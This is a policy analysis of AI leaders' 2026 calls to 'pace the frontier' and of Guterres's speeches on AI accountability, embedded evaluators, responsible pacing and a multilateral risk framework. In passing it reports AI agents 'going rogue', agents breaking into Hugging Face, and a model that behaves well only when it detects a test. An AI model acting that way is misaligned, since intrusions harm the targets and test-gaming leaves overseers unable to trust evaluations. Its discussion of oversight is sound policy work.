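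By "pacing the frontier" he meant that companies would keep training new models but take enough time to align each one, which means getting it to act as its developers intend, and to build safeguards around it. Outside evaluators would then confirm that they had done so. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from models too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He thought more capable models now made this research possible, and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

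Amodei wanted every frontier company to let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Nolan adds that its evaluators have the right to publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".

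He called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators too, and said that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally challenging and would need government support. One obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes a coordinated pause as the sharpest form of this problem. The same writer had already argued that legal uncertainty discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that policymakers could give such cooperation clearer protection.

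Amodei's last request was that the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. They could start with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports two further requests made the same day by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy. She wanted the US government to stop the sale of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China, and she wanted a national law requiring testing of frontier models and allowing the government to block unsafe ones.

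This would make negotiations with China difficult. Amodei presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the United States' lead in AI, so a Chinese official could reasonably see an offer to slow down together on those terms as a request that China stay behind.

### Support, dissent and Trump's "hoax" remark

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he said that the need to pace the frontier had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and promised that his company would admit independent evaluators too. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he also told employees OpenAI was considering slowing development. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence, AI as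 broadly capable as a person, is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also wanted a slower pace, according to the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026).

These men compete with one another, so their agreement was striking, but it was mostly agreement in principle. Altman's promise on evaluators was the most concrete part. None of them said how much his company would slow down, or when.

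Others suspected Amodei's motives. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic, Berkowitz reports. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was leading the race and still preparing to go public. He thought all of the proposals happened to benefit Anthropic.

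Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, distanced his company from the call on 16 September, the day of Guterres's press conference. According to AsiaOne, he said every AI company has to ensure its technology is safe. A company could take that duty seriously and still see no need to slow down with its rivals. But Zuckerberg's position leaves each company to judge its own work, which is what the companies' critics were complaining about.

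The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported on 13 September that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI. That week he called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax", and said that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "sick conspiracy". The claim he called a hoax was closer to Hubinger's than to Amodei's, because the botnet Amodei described could take over the internet without killing everyone, though it would still be a disaster. Someone could dismiss talk of extinction and still want protection from the botnet. But Trump also attacked efforts to limit AI, and Amodei's plan needed the US government's help with competition law and diplomacy.

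### What Guterres told reporters

Guterres said that a growing number of the people building AI were sounding the alarm because development was outpacing the understanding of its risks. Some called for a pause, he said, and many for guardrails. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), the fullest account of his remarks, he said that the world must not ignore such concerns, "especially by those on the frontlines of the development of AI".

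Guterres was appealing to the authority of the people who build AI, as he had in June 2023. The appeal has some force because they know their systems better than outsiders do and stand to lose money if development slows. Palihapitiya's objection weakens it, because a company that is already ahead might gain from limits on everyone. The objection is weaker against Coxon, who gave up his job, and against the employees who signed the July letter.

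AsiaOne says that Guterres was referring to Amodei's proposal. This is the reporter's interpretation, and it is plausible because Guterres spoke four days after the essay, but he does not name Amodei in any of the remarks quoted by AsiaOne or Xinhua. The proposal also does not fully match what Guterres went on to criticise, which was voluntary pauses. Amodei had proposed a slower pace and said explicitly that training would continue.

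Guterres then said that governments' first responsibility is to protect their citizens, including from AI. "National action is essential", he said, but no government could do the job alone because neither AI nor its risks stop at borders. He started with the duty of governments, reversing Amodei's order, in which Anthropic acts first and governments make others follow. He also gave governments a reason to act that they already accept, since a minister who doubts that AI could end humanity still has to protect the country's hospitals and power stations from cyberattacks.

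Guterres twice warned of a "race to the bottom" on AI safety. Amodei had used the same phrase about companies cutting corners to beat their rivals to market. Guterres applied it to a world of geopolitical divides, where a government that fears falling behind has a reason to regulate its own companies less strictly. Each relaxation gives the rival government a reason to relax its rules too, so both can end up with weaker safeguards than either wanted. Guterres feared this race could end in a "gigantic disaster", but he did not say what the disaster would be.

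Guterres said international cooperation is "more necessary than ever" at a time when the world faces "runaway artificial intelligence, the climate crisis, and the intolerable deepening of inequalities". He did not rank the three threats. He had often paired AI with climate change, but naming inequality as a third existential threat was new.

### The case against voluntary pauses

According to Xinhua, Guterres said that voluntary pauses would not address the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. These are three separate weaknesses, and the dispute among the companies helps to explain them.

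Suppose two companies in different countries are each six months from releasing a model that could break into most computer networks. One pauses work for half a year to study the danger, while the other releases its model on time. The public faces the same danger on the same date as it would have without the pause, and the more careful company has lost its position. Since AI crosses borders, the pause doesn't even protect people in that company's own country. The pause failed because it was isolated. Global Issues explains "isolated" as limited to only a few countries, and the same reasoning applies to them as to companies.

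Anthropic itself had made much the same argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes the company as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Downes doubted that Amodei's measures would deal with the risks he described.

If both companies promised to stop, neither could see what the other was running in its data centres, and each would know that the other could gain by cheating. Each would therefore have a reason to carry on quietly, even if both would prefer that both stopped. A promise that nobody can check does little to remove this suspicion. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier also did so "in a verifiable manner".

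Amodei meant the embedded evaluators to solve this problem, and called them the key step to making any commitment verifiable. Karpf thought they would fail without the force of law. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators on a fifth of that would eventually apply to work at the company they were checking. If they earned as much as its staff, the money would come from Anthropic's investors. He thought the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

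The evaluators' right to publish partly addresses this objection, because an evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the public. But Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the evaluation group Amodei gave as an example. An inspection that a company could end whenever it liked would not reassure a rival, let alone a rival government.

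Without an agreed definition, a pause can also apply unevenly, even when everyone means well, and the company that defines it most loosely gains the most. One company might stop training new models while another only delays a release and keeps using its unreleased model to build the next one, and both could say they had paused. OpenAI had recently held back its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. Berkowitz wrote that the company would slow the model's development, while Gibson wrote that it had delayed the launch. The difference matters a great deal if the main danger is AI that builds better AI, since that work happens inside the company before any launch.

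There is still a case for voluntary action. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established". He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He saw a voluntary slowdown as a stopgap, which is easier to defend than the idea that companies can solve the problem alone. Companies can also follow one another's example, as Altman did when he promised to admit evaluators on the day Amodei made the same promise. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, so this doesn't show that rivals would copy a pause. Guterres's objection therefore seems right about pauses as a solution, though it leaves room for using them to gain some time while governments negotiate.

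By November, Amodei had moved closer to this view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation covering embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators by then. Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

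### Contact between rivals, and a possible summit

According to Xinhua, Guterres said that if people want AI development to slow once it becomes too risky, they need "more than good intentions". He did not say that the risks were already too great or that companies should slow down now. He wanted countries to reach a shared understanding of how to develop AI safely, and to identify when increasingly powerful systems may need "stronger safeguards, or additional measures". In practice, governments would have to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a model's ability to carry out a major cyberattack unaided, and on what a company must do when one appears.

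Guterres expected the Scientific Panel to supply the evidence for these discussions. In its preliminary report in July, the Panel had listed the difficulty of controlling AI among the risks of rapid, unchecked use, along with harm to users' mental health and the use of AI as a destructive tool. But the Panel can only advise, and he did not say who should decide whether a system had become too dangerous.

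Guterres thought the countries with the "highest capacity in the frontiers of AI" should go first. He asked them to establish contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. This is more modest than a treaty, and it suits leading powers that distrust each other, because they can share information about accidents without agreeing on much else. Guterres made no distinction between democracies and other states, whereas Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate among themselves and to approach authoritarian states as well, though he said the steps need not happen strictly in order. A standard that leaves out China is still isolated and uneven in Guterres's sense, however well American companies keep to it.

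In his interview with Lederer of the Associated Press the next day, he called AI "a universal problem" and said that the leading countries should also set up mechanisms for transparency. He said they should then help to build a mechanism, "ideally" multilateral, to "guarantee that risks can be avoided". "Ideally" suggests that he did not expect a multilateral mechanism soon. No mechanism could guarantee that people avoid every risk, so the phrase is better read as a goal.

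At the press conference, Guterres ruled out an AI summit in the coming week because there was not enough time to prepare one. He said the UN would explore "practical ideas and approaches in the immediate days ahead" and that he would raise AI in his talks with leaders.

He also said it was "absolutely essential to have everybody on board" at any summit, companies as well as governments, and he hoped this would be possible. Zuckerberg had distanced himself from a coordinated slowdown that same day, and the president of the country with the most advanced AI companies was calling the danger a hoax. A summit without either of them could still reach an agreement, but it would have the same weakness he had just found in voluntary pauses. Guterres had only three and a half months left in office to arrange a summit.

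### Why inequality was on the list

Guterres told Lederer that he included inequality because it drives instability and conflict. His argument therefore depends on how much of the world's conflict inequality causes, and he offered no evidence for how much it causes in the interview.

Some of his other remarks that day suggest that conflict also worsens inequality. He said that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East were having "a dramatic impact" on the world economy. Food prices, energy prices and interest rates were rising, and developing countries were finding it very hard to respond to their people's needs. If poor countries suffer most from wars they did not start, then conflict deepens inequality, which may lead to more conflict. Guterres did not make this argument himself, but it is probably the best one for treating inequality as something worse than an injustice.

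The three threats can also be read as belonging together because no country can deal with any of them alone, which was Guterres's point when he named them. A government can reduce inequality at home through taxes and public services, but it has much less influence over the gap between rich and poor countries, which depends partly on lending, debt and trade. Guterres wanted governments to overhaul the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to give emerging economies more weight.

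The same could be said of war, which he left out, although he spoke at length about Gaza and Ukraine at the press conference. A year earlier, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's Press Conference* (2025), he had opened the equivalent briefing with a longer list that included raging conflicts and growing impunity as well as an overheating planet, technologies "racing ahead without guardrails" and inequalities "widening by the hour". He had also counted runaway conflicts among the four ills of his Pandora's box speech in January 2025. If inequality is an existential threat because it leads to conflict, then conflict is at least as much of one. He may have wanted to separate slow-building dangers from the wars already on the Assembly's agenda, but he did not explain the choice. The next day, the Associated Press reported, he spoke of "at least three" existential problems.

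## What the speech of 22 September 2026 said about AI

Guterres put war first in his General Assembly speech, having left it off the list of existential threats he gave reporters six days earlier, on 16 September. The speech was about who has power, who lacks it, and how it is changing hands. He brought up AI near the beginning, when he warned that people were handing power to machines, and again as the last of four tests that he said would shape the future. He called the danger "technology without accountability". He asked the leading AI states to cooperate on safety, and all states to pace AI development responsibly and work towards a common framework for managing its risks.

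### Three shifts of power

Guterres began with his ten years in office. In InoSMI's Russian translation of the opening, *"Путь к многополярности". Гуттереш рассказал о будущем мира на ГА ООН* (2026), he speaks of long and brutal wars, deepening inequality and a climate crisis that had turned from an abstract threat into a daily reality. He said AI had developed so fast that it caught even its creators off guard. He regarded these as chapters of one story about power rather than as separate crises.

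He then described three shifts. Power was spreading among states as new centres of economic, political and technological influence emerged. It was also moving from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" (Louis, 2026, *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*). Their reach, he said, now extended across politics, economies, the flow of information, technological development and civic life. Guterres did not name an industry, but technology companies are the obvious case, and Louis introduces the remark as being about technology companies and entrepreneurs.

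The third shift Guterres described was from people to machines. "Humans are increasingly handing over power to machines", he said, giving as examples AI "agents going rogue" and lethal autonomous weapons going "from science fiction to military reality". A general who deploys a weapon that picks its own targets has chosen to give up a decision, and can choose to take it back. An agent that goes rogue does something its operators did not want, so nobody has handed it that power. Of the two examples, only the rogue agent counts as loss of control, and only if people can no longer correct or stop it.

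The Russian text is milder than "going rogue," which suggests a system acting against its users. In the Russian, agents behave more and more unpredictably, which could mean only that they surprise their users. Guterres named no incident, but OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In Geneva in July, he had said only that AI systems were making choices with less and less human oversight.

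These shifts mattered to him because the "mechanisms for collective action" that should deal with them were under growing strain, just as humanity faced what he called "an unprecedented convergence of threats". He thought the move to a world with several centres of power was irreversible. That world could be one of deals and distrust, with fragmented markets and shrinking cooperation, and he said it was mostly heading that way. Or it could become what he called "networked multipolarity", in which many powers compete under common rules and depend on one another. He hoped the second outcome would prevent the Great Fracture, the split into two rival blocs that he had been warning about since 2019.

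Guterres also told the superpowers that their power "isn't so super", a line AP used in the headline of *‘Your power isn’t so super’* (2026). According to InoSMI, he said that military power alone could not bring peace, economic power alone could not bring stability, and technological power alone could not guarantee security. The point about technology applies directly to AI, because governments often defend rapid AI development by saying that the country with the best systems will be the safest. He said the events of recent years had proved him right about the limits of power, but he did not give a technological example. The Hugging Face attack, which an American company's own agents caused, would have shown that a country can lead the world in AI and still be exposed to accidents at home.

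### The four tests

Guterres said the future would depend on "four great tests of power". Mahmud (2026), in *Guterres Warns World Faces Four Defining Tests of Power*, lists them as war and peace, inequality, climate change and AI. The Russian text has the same order, but the Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts inequality last. The order probably doesn't matter much. He called peace and security the first test, but nothing suggests that he put AI fourth because he thought it the least important.

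The four tests cover everything on his list of 16 September and add war. Inequality also fits more naturally among them, because calling it an existential threat needed the indirect argument that it leads to instability and conflict. Great wealth is a form of power, and he was talking about people who have too little wealth or power. "Never has humanity possessed so much wealth, knowledge and technological capability," he said, yet progress remained out of reach for billions of people.

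Guterres also described the climate crisis as an imbalance of power between generations, with "one generation consuming the future of the next". On this view, the companies and governments that control AI make decisions that nearly everyone else must live with, just as one generation's choices about the climate affect the next. The phrase "runaway AI" has a different emphasis, because it suggests that nobody is in control.

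### Data, computing capacity and algorithms

Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, gives the fullest English account of the AI passage. Guterres began by saying that territory, industry and finance had shaped the balance of power in the past, but that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determine it now.

A company needs data, computing capacity and algorithms to build an advanced AI system. It trains the system on enormous amounts of data using many thousands of specialised chips, and the algorithms are the methods by which the system learns. Computing capacity is the hardest of the three to copy. A good algorithm can spread through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs, but a rival that wants a large data centre has to buy the chips and find the electricity. This is one reason so few companies build the most advanced systems,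 and why governments that want to influence AI often start with chips.

Guterres said "this new power" was "highly-concentrated" and "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences". Moyo's opening sentence merges these complaints into the claim that the concentration of power is outpacing people's ability to manage the risks. But Guterres described the technology itself as racing ahead, with a few people controlling it.

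The distinction between concentration and speed matters because their remedies can conflict. A government worried about concentration would want more countries and companies to have powerful AI, but every new developer is another one that has to agree to go slowly. A government worried about speed might prefer to deal with three or four large companies, and those companies would benefit from limits that keep newcomers out. Chamath Palihapitiya had accused Amodei of wanting something like this. Guterres asked for both careful development and wider access, and it would be hard to design rules for the first that don't prevent the second.

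Guterres then reminded the Assembly that he had warned about AI in his first address to the general debate, in 2017, as he had reminded his audience in Geneva in July. *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, published by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), describes the 2017 speech as "an early call for AI controls". That description is generous, because Guterres saw the danger early but proposed a forum for discussion rather than controls.

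### "Technology without accountability"

Guterres then said, in the best-known lines of the AI passage, "The danger is not technology. The danger is technology without accountability." He explained this as "capability without oversight" and "decision-making without transparency".

Capability without oversight means someone has built a powerful system and nobody outside can check it. Suppose a company trains a model that can find unknown flaws in the software banks use. If only the company knows this, it alone decides whether to warn the banks, restrict the model or sell access to it. Oversight would mean an outsider could test the model and had the authority to step in.

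The other phrase may refer to decisions that AI systems make about people. For example, if a welfare office stops someone's payments because a program flagged the case, and no official can explain why, that person cannot challenge the decision. The phrase may instead refer to decisions that companies make about AI, such as when to release a model and which test results to withhold. The passage is about concentrated power, which favours the second reading, but Guterres had spoken in Geneva about machines that make decisions, so he could well have meant both.

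Neither phrase fully covers accountability. People are accountable when they must answer to someone who can examine what they did and penalise them for it. Transparency and oversight deal mostly with the examination. A company could publish every test result, admit inspectors and then ignore the inspectors' findings without facing any consequences.

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI systems. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," he said, according to Xinhua. He repeated his comparison from Geneva with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries in which a regulator can ground an aircraft, withdraw a drug or close a reactor. He also warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", meaning that commanders should not be able to blame an algorithm for a killing.

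The idea had been in his speeches for years. In July 2026 he wrote in a social media post quoted by Common Dreams, "If AI is to be trusted, those who build it must be accountable". In September he went further and said that the lack of accountability was the danger. The change is politically useful because governments that welcome AI and companies that sell it can both agree that technology is not the problem, as long as they don't have to settle what accountability would involve.

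He also said, as he had at the press conference, that the people developing AI were now sounding the alarm themselves. The UN's own experts supported this point. According to UNRIC, the Scientific Panel had warned earlier in the summer that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Shortly before the general debate, the panel published a further brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control. Guterres could therefore cite scientists the Assembly had appointed, as well as executives whose motives his listeners might doubt.

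### Requests to the leading AI states

Guterres called on governments, especially those with the greatest AI capabilities, to take more responsibility for the risks. He wanted them to set up mechanisms for dialogue, transparency and cooperation, and he compared this with what rivals had done about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He asked the countries at the forefront of AI to tell one another about new safety risks, test and evaluate systems together, and work towards shared safeguards.

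Moyo does not say which countries he meant, but the United States and China lead in AI. The later requests on the list are harder for them.

Sharing information is the easiest. If testers in one country found that a model behaved well only when it detected a test, they could warn the other country to look for the same fault. The warning need not include the model or how it was built, but it would still reveal how advanced the model was, which a government that regards AI as a military asset may not want to disclose.

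Cooperation on testing requires more. When an American and a Chinese laboratory each report that a model is safe, neither can learn much from the other's report unless both looked for the same dangers and used comparable methods. Common tests would fix this, but they would also require each side to discuss what it considers dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and some officials on each side may value that skill.

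Common safeguards are the most difficult, because each government would have to impose them on its own companies and trust the other to do the same. This is probably why Guterres asked the countries only to "work towards" them.

The main addition to his requests of 16 September was cooperation on testing. This is sensible, because it is hard to know whether guardrails work if nobody can test them.

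Guterres did not want the leading states to settle the matter alone. "Because this affects us all, global coordination is indispensable," he said. Two or three powers could reach a deal faster than 193 states could, but the other states would then live under limits they had no part in setting, which he had complained about in Geneva. He wanted the powers to start talking and the UN's existing arrangements to bring in everyone else. He named the Global Digital Compact, which he credited with establishing universal principles, along with the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel.

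### Responsible pacing

After listing what the UN had already built, Guterres said the next phase should focus on the responsible pacing of AI development and additional safeguards against emerging risks. By responsible pacing, he meant matching the speed of development to people's ability to manage the risks.

Suppose a company can produce a stronger model every four months, but outside testers need six months to learn whether each one is safe. After a year, the company is on its third model and the testers have just finished the second. Under responsible pacing, the company would hold back the next model until the testers caught up. It could also pay for more testers. If they cut testing to four months, the company would not have to slow down.

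A pause lasts for a set time, whatever anyone learns during it, whereas pacing lets work continue once people understand the risks well enough. Pacing is easier to defend to people who want the benefits of AI soon, because it gives companies a reason to invest in safety research instead of waiting for a date to pass. It is also easier to weaken, because someone has to decide when people understand a risk well enough, and a company in a hurry will be inclined to think that they do.

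Amodei had called for "pacing the frontier" ten days before the speech, and Altman had used the same phrase when he agreed with him. Guterres probably took the word from them, though he had not used it in the remarks reported from his press conference. Guterres and Amodei both wanted development to continue while outsiders checked that it was safe, but Guterres did not share Amodei's aim of keeping the American lead.

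The example above assumes that the danger begins when a company releases a model. A serious pacing rule would also have to cover unreleased models that a company uses to build its next model. Guterres did not say whether his rule would do so.

### The AI risk management framework

Guterres asked states to work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework backed by independent oversight. He gave less detail about this proposal than about any other in the speech, though it was the most ambitious.

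Banks, hospitals and chemical plants routinely practise risk management. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each outcome would be, decide how much risk to accept, take precautions, and check whether the precautions work. Such frameworks already exist for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published one in 2023 under nearly the same name, but it is voluntary, and organisations apply it to themselves.

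The words "multilateral" and "independent" therefore matter most. In a multilateral framework, states would agree on how to carry out these steps, so that a risk too great to accept in one country would also be too great in another. Under independent oversight, someone other than the company would judge whether it had done the work properly. Together they would address the criticisms of voluntary pauses that Guterres had made six days earlier. A framework that all the leading states joined would not be isolated, common rules would apply more evenly, and outside checks would let rivals verify one another's claims.

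Guterres gave more detail in November. Xinhua reports that he wanted states to set common baselines for the most advanced AI, settle on common methods of assessing and checking its risks, and agree on safeguards to match. A baseline might, for example, bar companies from releasing a model that can take over a power grid unless they have shown that users can't make it do so. A common method would specify how to test for that ability, and the test results would determine the safeguards. He had also asked for baselines and common methods in Geneva in July, and the framework would make them permanent.

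Guterres did not say whether the framework would be binding, which body would provide oversight, or whether that body could stop a release or only criticise it. This vagueness made the proposal easier to support. His 2023 idea of an AI agency was also easier to welcome because it was vague, but no such agency followed.

*UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, a Reuters report (Slodkowski, 2026), opens by saying that Guterres urged world leaders "to regulate artificial intelligence". This is a fair summary of the direction of his proposals, because pacing and oversight would need rules to have much effect. But "regulate" and "curbs" are the reporter's words, and they sound firmer than a request to work towards a framework.

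### Developing countries, children and killer robots

Guterres said that AI governance should also deal with the digital divide and make sure developing countries share in the benefits. "Artificial intelligence must be shaped by humanity, with humanity and for all humanity," he told the Assembly. He was reworking a line from July, when he called for AI "by humanity, with humanity, for all humanity".

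This part of the speech could affect support for the rest. Most of the Assembly's members do not build frontier AI, and a government with few AI systems of its own may see little reason to support rules about pacing them. It has more reason if the same agreement brings it computing power, training and a say in the rules. In July Guterres had made this idea specific by promising to propose a Global Fund for AI to the Assembly soon. Moyo's account of the September speech includes only the general idea.

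He then named two matters on which he thought states should easily agree. "Children must never become the test subjects for unregulated systems," he said. This recalls his complaint in Geneva about an experiment being run on whole societies without their consent. That complaint is strongest for children, because they can't give meaningful consent. He objected to unregulated systems and did not ask for a ban on children using AI. The pledge he had proposed in July would have allowed children to use a system once a company had shown, under independent oversight, that it was safe for them.

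Guterres also asked the states to resolve "that life-and-death decisions must never be surrendered to machines", and added that "killer robots must have no place in our future". Taken literally, the first statement covers not only weapons but also, for example, a hospital program that decides which patient gets the last intensive-care bed. He may have intended this, since he had said in July that a human must make the decisions in healthcare and answer for them.

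On weapons, the speech was simpler than Guterres's formal position of 2023, which left room for argument about weapons that could supposedly comply with the laws of war. "No place in our future" leaves no such room, but it is a slogan, not a draft treaty. He had also wanted states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026, which had only three months left. In November he was still asking them to start negotiating urgently, so they were clearly going to miss the deadline.

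### Where the word "existential" occurs

The Associated Press story on ABC News opens with all three of the existential threats Guterres had listed, but in the words of its reporter, Edith Lederer, without quotation marks. Reports like this can give the impression that he repeated the list in the speech. Lederer had good reason to connect the two, since he had spoken to her about existential problems in their interview five days earlier.

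In the Russian text, Guterres opened the speech by surveying the state of the world but did not list existential threats or use any word for "existential". He spoke of "an unprecedented convergence of threats", meaning that many dangers had arrived at once, without saying that any of them could end humanity. He counted four great problems of the age and called them tests.

Reporters quote Guterres using the word "existential" only in the passage about the Cold War. Lederer writes that he urged AI rivals to come together, as the Cold War rivals had done, "to manage shared existential risks". The phrase may refer only to the risk of nuclear war that the United States and the Soviet Union had to manage. Moyo quotes the sentence that completes the comparison, in which Guterres says that AI "demands the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency" today. On that reading, he called nuclear war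 an existential risk and said that AI deserves equal seriousness. Lederer's sentence applies the phrase to both. The difference is small in practice, because the comparison itself implies that he thinks AI could be extremely dangerous. But the speech is weak evidence that he called AI an existential threat that day, while the press conference is strong evidence that he did so on 16 September.

Guterres was not generally reluctant to use the word "existential" in front of the Assembly, as his 2024 address had shown. A news report from September 2023, *The UN chief summons world leaders to action*, says that he "ticked off a list of 'existential threats'" there, from climate change to disruptive technologies like AI. The report quotes only the words "existential threats" from him, so AI may be the reporter's example. If it was Guterres's own, he was already counting AI among the existential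 threats four months before his Davos speech of January 2024, which otherwise seems to be the first time he did so.

Guterres did not say why he left the list out. He may have done so because the theme of power had replaced it. He may also have preferred "accountability" as a less provocative word than "existential", since he was asking Washington for cooperation days after Trump's "hoax" remark.

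### The speech compared with his earlier statements

The table compares the 2026 speech with five earlier statements. For September 2025, it combines Guterres's address to the Assembly with his remarks to the Security Council the next day. He told the Assembly that technology must be "our servant, not our master", according to Digital Watch. He gave the Council four priorities, according to UN News (2025): human control over the use of force, coherent global regulation, reliable information, and closing the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries.

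| Occasion | Danger | Condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017, General Assembly | Harm to jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies" | People handle new technology irresponsibly | A forum for states, companies, academics and civil society |
| July 2023, Security Council | Misuse by terrorists, criminals or states; "existential risks", attributed to AI's creators | Governments fail to act | A new UN body; a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 |
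| January 2025, Davos | An existential threat alongside the climate crisis and nuclear weapons | AI expands ungoverned | The Global Digital Compact |
| September 2025, General Assembly and Security Council | Surveillance, cyberattacks, fabricated media, possible mass destruction | There are no guardrails | Universal guardrails; the Panel and the Dialogue; a weapons treaty by 2026 |
| July 2026, Geneva | Speed, concentrated power, damage to truth, machines that decide | Human oversight declines; societies have not consented | Common baselines and tests; a child safety pledge; a Global Fund; a weapons ban |
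| September 2026, General Assembly | Concentrated power advancing faster than understanding; agents "going rogue" | There is no accountability | Shared safety information and testing; responsible pacing; a risk management framework with independent oversight; no killer robots |

The condition column has changed less than the others. In every statement, Guterres tied the danger to how people handle the technology. "Without accountability" is the latest version of "ungoverned" and "without guardrails", but it is more specific, because a country can have rules on AI and still have nobody who enforces them against the companies.

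The clearest new element of the speech is its request about speed. Guterres had complained since 2017 that AI was moving too fast, but he had nearly always proposed helping governments catch up through forums, expert advice and new institutions. Responsible pacing asks developers to wait for governments. He had come close to this request on 16 September, when he spoke about what people would need if they wanted AI development to slow, but on 22 September he made it part of the UN's next phase of work.

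The framework Guterres called for was partly new. In Davos in January 2024, he had asked governments to work with technology companies on risk management frameworks. By September 2026, he wanted states to build a common framework, and he had added independent oversight, which he had linked to children's safety in July. The speech also gave more weight to the behaviour of AI systems than his first Assembly address in 2017, when he worried about AI's effects on jobs and security. In 2026, agents going rogue were one of his two examples of power passing from people to machines.

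## The comparison with nuclear weapons and the Cold War

Guterres mentioned the Cold War to argue that rivals can cooperate. ABC News and Moyo quote his lines about managing "shared existential risks" and about "the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency". A listener could read these lines as claiming both that AI could be as destructive as nuclear weapons and that governments that distrust each other can still manage a shared danger.

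### What Guterres compared

In the words quoted from him, Guterres makes only the claim about governments. Clarity of purpose and urgency are qualities of a response, and a government might need both for a danger much smaller than nuclear war. The mention of nuclear weapons comes from Moyo, who paraphrases Guterres as saying that the Cold War rivals set up mechanisms to reduce misunderstandings, manage escalation and prevent catastrophe. This is a reasonable reading, because nuclear war was the danger those rivals shared. But Moyo does not report Guterres as saying that AI is equally destructive, and Slodkowski's Reuters report leaves the comparison out. People who remember Guterres putting AI on a par with nuclear war are probably thinking of the developers' warning that he relayed in June 2023.

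Guterres had used arms control as an example of successful cooperation before. Global Issues reports that in September 2025 he told the Security Council the world had "risen to the challenge" of dangerous technologies, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", by agreeing on rules and building institutions. In 2021 he said that the Great Fracture he feared would be "far less predictable than the Cold War", according to The Hindu's *U.N. chief Antonio Guterres urges U.S.-China dialogue, warns of divisions at UNGA*. He seems to see the Cold War as a dangerous rivalry that at least had some rules.

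There is much less evidence for the destructive power of AI than for that of nuclear weapons. Two bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Japan in 1945, and physicists can calculate what a larger one would do to a city, whereas the worst outcomes from AI are still forecasts. The UN's Scientific Panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack the day before the speech, and Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, summarises it as warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. That risk is a good reason to act, but it does not make AI as dangerous as weapons that can already destroy whole countries.

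AI could also contribute to a nuclear war. According to Klare, Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council in 2025 that his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. In November 2026 Guterres again warned against building AI into nuclear command systems, according to Xinhua.

The claim about governments can be right even if AI is far less dangerous than nuclear weapons, because it requires only that each government believe an accident in the other country could hurt its own people. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Guterres turned the issue into "a science-fiction movie" and Trump turned it into "a nonissue". Hoffmann thought the interesting debate was about which mechanisms actually provide control. The Cold War rivals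 tried several mechanisms for controlling nuclear weapons.

### Warnings between rivals

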